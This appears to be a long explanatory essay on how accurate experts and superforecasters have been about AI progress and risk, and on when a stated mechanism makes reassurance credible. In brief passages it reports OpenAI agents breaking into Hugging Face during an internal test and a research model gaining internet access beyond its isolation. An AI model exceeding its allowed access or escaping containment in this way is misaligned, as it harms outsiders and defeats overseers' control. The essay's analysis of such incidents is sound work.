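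A listener who is unsure whether an expert's skill extends to a question can weight the expert's estimate by the chance that it does. Suppose the listener would put a danger at 10% without the expert, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert's skill extends to this question. If the expert says 0.1%, the listener should arrive at about 5%, halfway between the two estimates. If an equally good forecaster had said 40% instead, the listener should arrive at 25%. Lowering the expert's estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% would barely change the listener's estimate, but evidence that raised the chance that the skill extends to this question from 50% to 80% would lower it from about 5% to 2.1%.

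## How accurate have experts and superforecasters been about AI?

Since 2022, most experts and superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and superforecasters have usually been further off than experts. Forecasts that AI would have little early effect on output and jobs have held up better. Forecasts of catastrophe cannot yet be checked against outcomes, but researchers have tested whether people who expect catastrophe forecast nearer events better or worse than others do.

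### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The test comes from the XPT, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. (Some summaries swap the two figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so the larger figure must be theirs.)

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the format to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team reviewed other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words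 explaining them.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that FRI promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once the outcomes were clear. Outcomes in years like 2100 were too far off for this, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best.

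Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other forecasters' opinions, and nobody has shown that people who do this well are more accurate about the distant future. Rose Hadshar, in a summary of the AI results written with FRI, reports that participants with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That fifth was only five people, so the result is weak support for an expert's claim that better forecasters worry less. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers.

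| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

FRI counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of this by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Only 29 AI experts answered, so inviting a few different experts could have changed their group's estimate noticeably.

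In the XPT, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. This is some evidence against the idea that the gap exists because people who study disasters exaggerate all of them. Karger points out that the groups had a historical base rate for asteroids but nothing comparable for AI.

Superforecasters and experts also disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. The median superforecaster expected it in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under the same assumption about AGI's arrival, the experts' estimate was six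 times as high.

### Why the two sides did not converge

After four months of discussion, participants still disagreed nearly as much as they had at the start on the questions that divided them most, according to a review of the tournament by FRI and Avital Morris. FRI had expected the discussion to bring the groups closer together.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed. A forecaster may soon look foolish for being wrong about next year's benchmark scores, but not for being wrong about the year 2100. In support, they found that the people most convinced of AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

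The extreme long-range forecasts also have an innocent explanation, since these participants may expect AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people. The misjudgment of other people's opinions is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that some worried participants overestimated how common their view was.

The discussions may also have been too shallow to change minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the small fraction of participants he met, and he thought 59 questions were too many for anyone to explore a disagreement thoroughly. In mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, many superforecasters told him that recent progress looked like the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments in AI, and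 he struggled to find evidence that would persuade them otherwise.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions and had published the results in a report. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from FRI, summarises that report. Four of the outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic subjects from law to physics) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems achieved that in July 2025.

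| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters are well calibrated, AI should do better than their median forecast about half the time. The probability they gave to results at least as good as the actual ones should therefore average about 50% over many questions, not 100%. Both groups were well below 50%, and superforecasters were much further below it than experts.

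If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so together they may provide as little evidence as one typical outcome, which would make the ratio less than 3 to 1. The true figure is somewhere between. That is a good reason to prefer the experts on this subject, but well short of proof that they understand AI better in general.

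The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow.

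Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

Individual participants, however, failed to beat two rules that required no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. A government with access to several forecasters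 should therefore combine their answers and also ask what would happen if the current trend continued.

FRI then compared each person's accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of the risks of various disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results gave officials no reason to discount worried participants' warnings or to give them extra weight.

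Given this result, superforecasters cannot use their short-range accuracy to show that an estimate of 0.38% is better than one of 3%, and worried experts cannot use the Olympiad result to show the opposite. This is partly because, as Morris notes, the two sides had agreed about many of the questions.

### Mathematics

The largest errors since 2025 have been in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and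 the public gave similar answers.

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The researchers' median predicted date was 28 years too late.

The LEAP forecast was less wrong than it looks. A single surprise doesn't show that forecasters who said 10% were badly calibrated. Some panellists also gave low answers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what they believed AI could do. The question may not officially resolve in AI's favour by 2027, even though the hypothesis has been proved.

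Other panellists did doubt the technology. One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematical work of this kind at all, and several thought it would take entirely new designs. LEAP's report also quotes two outside authorities who made opposite claims in 2025. In January, the chief executive of Google DeepMind said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". In June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the problem DeepMind had been working on, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The DeepMind forecast was about two months too early and named the wrong company, but it was much closer than the Clay Institute's reassurance.

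Forecasters have been surprised even about the near future. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Alexander adds that some forecasting specialists see no systematic failure. They have a point, because one unexpected advance can make many AI forecasts wrong at once. But forecasters have made the same kind of error for several years in a row, which is hard to attribute to a single surprise.

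Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panellists' forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030.

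### Programming and longer tasks

In late 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

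The experts were too pessimistic, but a percentage from such a small test exaggerates how wrong they were. The test had only 15 problems, so the 33% score, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, means five correct answers. A reader of the post noted that four earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

METR measures AI's ability to carry out long tasks by its time horizon. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that an AI succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. When LEAP asked forecasters about this measure in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting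 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the forecasts and the result. Before the survey closed, AI had already made most of the progress predicted for the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours for the end of 2026, and in October he still thought that was on track.

### Comparing the groups

Todd's article ranks several groups by how well they anticipated the 18 months to October 2026. He puts superforecasters and the general public last, because they underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen.

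The ranking agrees with the XPT's results on AI, but it is an informal comparison by Todd, who has a stake in the answer. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He does report his own misses, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. But the groups did not all answer the same questions, and many questions concern benchmarks, on which AI companies try hard to do well.

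He offers two explanations for his errors that probably apply to other people too. In early 2025, progress had recently sped up, and nobody knew whether this would last. In many of his forecasts, he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread small gains at the bottom of a scale. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has doubled its score, and another doubling or two may come just as quickly. A forecaster who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect just a few more points the next year.

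### A survey that got benchmarks about right

People who expected the faster trend to continue did better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. Most found the survey through its newsletter or X posts. They were mainly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts with the results.

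| Measure for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
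| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it appears, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% when many people answered. Even so, this group expected 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists, answering several months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

The result contradicts the common reassurance that people who worry about AI exaggerate what it can do. This worried group's forecasts were about right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the company did.

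But respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. If anything, they were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. As in the XPT, accuracy about the coming year was a poor guide to who was right about the long run.

### When experts expected too much

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a test METR ran in early 2025 of whether AI tools helped experienced programmers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Before the results came in, machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 38%, economists predicted 39%, and the developers themselves expected 24%.

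The developers took 19% longer with AI. The sample was small, so the true slowdown could have been between 2% and 39%, but even 2% would have contradicted every group's forecast. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Unlike the errors about benchmarks, this one concerned tools that were already in use, and the experts were wrong about the direction of the effect. The tools performed well on tests, but the developers had to write instructions, wait for answers and correct code that did not fit large projects they knew well. The trial is also a reason for caution about company surveys in which employees estimate how much AI speeds them up, since those employees may be no better at judging this than METR's developers were.

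METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025 and reported the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study, so it may have missed the ones on which AI helped most. The slowdown in the first trial was a real finding about the tools of early 2025, but it is old evidence about AI at the end of 2026.

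People who warn about rapid progress have misjudged its pace too. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months.

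The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The group also concluded that AI had sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

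The group graded its own predictions, but it did not choose the most flattering method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a pace of 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. The group preferred to average across categories because nearly half the predictions were about computing power, which it considered less important than what AI could do. Todd cites a later update that puts the pace at 70–90%. By that estimate, the scenario was too fast, but closer to what happened than the median forecast of almost any survey.

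Company leaders have made bolder claims that failed. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, he said this had come true within Anthropic, but he had not limited his prediction to Anthropic, and it was plainly false of the software industry as a whole.

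Todd reads a leader's forecast of six months as six to eighteen months. This adjustment would have worked well for some recent claims about AI models, but it would have left the robotaxi claim far too optimistic. Self-driving cars have to deal with roads, regulators and rare accidents, and forecasts that depend on such things have tended to be years too early.

### Growth, jobs and revenue

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now. Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. Economists and others who warned against expecting an immediate boom or mass unemployment gave accurate reassurance, even when AI was scoring higher on tests than any forecast had predicted.

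However, forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were too low. Most LEAP panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion in July.

These results are compatible because the US economy is so large. Even if every customer were American, $100 billion would be only about 0.3% of national output. AI companies can therefore double their sales several times before the change shows up clearly in growth figures. Epoch AI cites a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI becomes more impressive at the rate optimists about progress expect, but more useful at the rate sceptics expect. The revenue figures suggest that the claim about usefulness is already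 less true than it was.

### How far the record supports each kind of reassurance

A claim that AI will not be able to do something for many years deserves a substantial discount if it rests mainly on expert agreement. Since 2022, the typical forecast of AI's performance on tests has been too low, and experts had usually reasoned that progress would slow or that a new kind of problem would prove much harder. An official can ask the expert what would happen if the present trend continued, and why they expect it not to. The discount should be smaller for claims about messy work in real organisations, because METR's trial and the self-driving car forecasts show that people can overestimate how soon a capable system will be useful in practice.

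Reassurance about the economy has been accurate so far, but simply predicting no change would also have been right. The forecasts also covered only the first few years of widespread AI use. A correct forecast that AI would barely affect employment by 2026 is little evidence about 2036, especially since the same forecasters underestimated how quickly businesses would start paying for AI.

The record does not directly support either reassurance or warnings about catastrophe, but it does affect which of the XPT's figures to use. For a reader who now thinks AGI is very likely by 2070, the relevant estimates are the ones that assume it, 1% from superforecasters and 6% from AI experts. Faster progress cannot settle the remaining disagreement between the two groups.

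The superforecasters also did not mean their low figure as advice to ignore the subject. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They put nuclear war first only when dividing a $50 billion budget from scratch, in the survey after the tournament.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result will be evidence only about how fast AI develops.

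## When does a stated mechanism make reassurance more credible?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants' accuracy on short-range questions barely predicted their beliefs about catastrophe, so a policymaker who wants to compare reassurances about catastrophe has to examine the experts' reasons. The most useful reason is a mechanism, a causal account of why the danger will not occur. Someone who says that airliners rarely crash is citing a base rate, while someone who says that a plane can stay in the air on one engine if the other fails is giving a mechanism, which an inspector can check by shutting down an engine during a test flight.

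A reassurance without a stated mechanism is only as credible as the expert who gives it. A mechanism gives other people something to check, so it can help a listener who doesn't know how often the expert gives reassurances. But anyone can invent a plausible mechanism, so listeners need a way to identify the useful ones.

### Three tests

A mechanism makes reassurance more credible if it passes three tests:

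1. The expert identifies the step that blocks the harm.
2. The account predicts something that a rival account does not.
3. The expert says in advance what would show that the step has failed.

The common reassurance that language models "only predict text" fails all three tests. It describes how a model produces its output but doesn't identify a harm that this prevents. A model that predicts text can write a computer program, and if other software runs that program, the model's text can cause actions. People who consider the models dangerous agree that they predict text, so no observation could show which view is right.

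An expert could instead say: "This model cannot attack outside computers by itself, because it runs on machines with no outside connection, and staff check every program it writes before running it. If testers order it to contact an outside computer, it will fail, and so would a more capable model. A single outgoing connection would show that the barrier has broken."

In this case, the expert's explanation is that the missing connection stops the model from succeeding. Another possible explanation is that the model only lacks skill, in which case a more capable model would sometimes succeed, say on 10% of attempts. If a more capable model fails 20 independent attempts, that result would be certain under the expert's explanation but only about 12% likely under the other, so it favours the expert's explanation by about 8 to 1.

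In the rewritten claim, safety depends entirely on isolation, not on text prediction, and isolation can fail, as OpenAI found when a research model gained limited internet access. The claim is also much narrower than the original because it does not cover someone who asks the model for a harmful program and runs it elsewhere.

### Do good reasons go with accurate forecasts?

Forecasters' written reasons predict their accuracy, but only weakly. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score the explanations people wrote in tournaments funded by US intelligence. One set of explanations came from 485 paid online workers in 2019, and a larger set from the Good Judgment Project.

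The better forecasters more often compared the case with similar past cases and weighed opposing considerations. On the question of whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the next few months, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been two years earlier, which at least gives a starting point for estimating the probability.

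The correlation between using such comparisons and accuracy was 0.18 in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the Good Judgment data. Even at the higher figure, using them accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Giving many reasons on one side predicted accuracy no better than writing at length did.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) trained programs to tell the 500 most accurate users of a forecasting website from the 500 least accurate by their wording alone. The programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The better forecasters hedged more and wrote more about the past. But among forecasts by the same financial analyst, the more accurate ones contained fewer hedges. It may be that cautious people forecast better in general, but each person forecasts best when they have good grounds to feel sure. A minister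 therefore can't judge a reassurance by how much the expert hedges.

A government also cannot get much better judgment simply by rewarding good explanations. The Good Judgment Project told some participants that it would judge them on their reasoning. Those participants wrote about 21 more words per explanation, but Karvetski and colleagues found that their accuracy improved by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 from working in a team.

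Explaining something can also make people more confident without making them better informed. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Lee Ross and three other psychologists had people read a patient's case history and explain an event in the patient's later life. Even after learning that the event was hypothetical, they considered it more likely than people who had not explained it did. When an expert spends an hour telling a committee why AI cannot escape human control, both the expert and the committee may become more certain of it.

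Asking experts why their reassurance might be wrong helps. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down reasons their answer might be wrong. This fits the finding that better forecasters weigh conflicting considerations.

All these studies concern questions with known answers. They measured how people explained their forecasts but did not check whether the causes those people described were real. For a claim about a particular danger, the mechanism still needs checking.

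### The collider argument

Physicists made an unusually strong argument of this kind for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before it opened in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would grow and consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly cause similar collisions on the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many of them at much higher energies. If such collisions destroyed planets and stars, many of the stars we see would already be gone.

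This argument had a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap with a series of arguments, each needed only if the ones before it fail.

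Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost immediately. One that did not evaporate could be harmless in nature but dangerous in a collider only if it quickly lost its electric charge, and known physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate could not lose its charge either. If both arguments were wrong, the black hole might still need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. Any black hole that could grow faster than that would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Astronomers see many such stars that are far too old for this to be happening.

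The argument passes all three tests. It identifies what would stop the harm at each stage. It predicts that old white dwarfs exist, while the theory that fast-growing black holes are dangerous predicts that they do not. It would also weaken if, for example, astronomers found that far fewer cosmic rays strike these stars than physicists had assumed. No comparable argument exists for AI, because there is no natural record of superhuman AI systems operating over billions of years.

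### When the argument itself may be wrong

An earlier collider argument had a flaw that experts missed for years. A 1999 analysis that helped the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York to open put the chance of one kind of catastrophe below 2 in a billion per year. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if such catastrophes were common, only people on planets that had escaped them would be around to discuss them. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the machine had been safe enough, but nobody could have known in advance that the correction would be reassuring.

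Ord and colleagues conclude that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an expert argues that a risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. This is about 500 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

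| Chance the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0011% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

A second argument can greatly reduce the total risk. If it also has a 1% chance of being unsound, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, both fail in only one in 10,000 cases. If the risk is 5% when both fail, the total drops to about 0.0006%. This is why the series of arguments for the Large Hadron Collider was so much stronger than any one of them. Two arguments that share a mistaken assumption give much less protection, as do two experts with the same blind spot.

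A chance of error around 1% is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite one estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can enter at several levels. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low partly because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Theories about future AI have been tested much less than nuclear physics had been in 1954, so a 1% chance of a flaw would be optimistic for most arguments about future AI.

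The formula therefore makes extreme figures hard to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number may be right about the physics, but no listener can be that sure the argument contains no mistake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates for AI ranging from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument that catastrophe is impossible, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should say 0.5%. Someone who is 70% sure of an argument that implies a 99% risk, and would otherwise say 5%, should say about 71%.

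Critics object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since even dropping a pencil could conceivably end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

A more serious weakness is that nobody can measure the risk that would remain if the argument failed. In the table, lowering that risk from 5% to 0.1% makes the total about 46 times smaller. The formula still shows that the estimate depends partly on the expert's confidence in their own argument, which a listener can ask them to state.

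### AI as normal technology

The most developed mechanism for reassurance about AI comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but argue that the largest effects will take decades and that people can remain in control throughout. They present this as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and exclude military AI.

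A new AI method has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a software company, sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades to learn from experience on real roads, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. AI researchers can improve their methods quickly, but they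 cannot gather experience from hospitals, roads or drug trials at the same speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it gains power, and that people can withhold that power without solving every problem in the system. Operators can give an AI access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Companies that neglect such controls tend to lose customers or licences. For example, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they did not mean "normal" to trivialise the work of adapting.

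This is a far better reassurance than "zero concerns". Narayanan and Kapoor identify slow adoption and limits on access as the steps that block harm. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Believers in superhuman AI would dispute both predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they have not settled how small AI's advantage would have to be to count as a success for their view.

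The main reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the speed of adoption will depend on the boldest users of AI, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. It also disputes that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience would not need two decades.

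The most important users in this reply are the AI companies, which face little regulation and have strong reasons to use their best models for research. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and the resulting systems could then help overcome the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

The evidence so far supports each side in the area it focuses on. AI has had little effect on total employment, and the journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot perform any job from 2022 from start to finish. But METR's study suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. AI may well transform a research laboratory within months but take decades to transform a hospital.

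The dispute therefore depends on whether a system can do great harm before most of the economy has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise mainly from deployment. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could use them. Although the harm was limited, the incident shows that slow adoption does not protect outsiders during a developer's own tests. Their safety then depends entirely on control of the system, which failed in this case.

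The view also needs a clearer sign that it is wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". But the AI Futures Project predicts extremely fast, continuous growth, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong without a discontinuity ever occurring. A dated measure would be more useful, such as a level of AI-driven research speed or a share of working hours that they would not expect before 2030.

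### A mechanism that failed

The claim that language models only predict text often leads to a more testable claim, that they can only rearrange what people already know. One AI expert surveyed in Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* wrote that current models lacked the "reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge".

Anyone who took this to mean that language models could not produce important new mathematics had a mechanism that passed the three tests. It identified a missing ability, it predicted that models would prove no major new theorems, and one correct proof would refute it. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 did so. (The expert in Field's survey was describing the models of the time, so the proof does not show that this narrower statement was wrong.)

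A mechanism that passes the three tests may therefore still be false, but policymakers can find out whether it is. By contrast, no number of proofs by AI could refute the claim that "AI does not really understand mathematics", because its supporters can always say that a proof did not require real understanding.

Other reassurances relied on the same supposed barrier. An expert might have said that AI cannot help design a new pathogen because it only repeats published knowledge. That reason no longer works, although the conclusion could still be right. A computer can check a proof in full, but biologists have to test a pathogen in a laboratory, which may be a real obstacle. An expert who still believes the conclusion now has to give that reason, or another one, with evidence.

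### Testing a warning

The same standard applies to arguments for high risk. An expert who warns of harm should identify the step that leads to it, predict something that a reassuring account does not, and say what would show the warning to be mistaken. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out arguments from both sides premise by premise, including those LeCun and Yampolskiy gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

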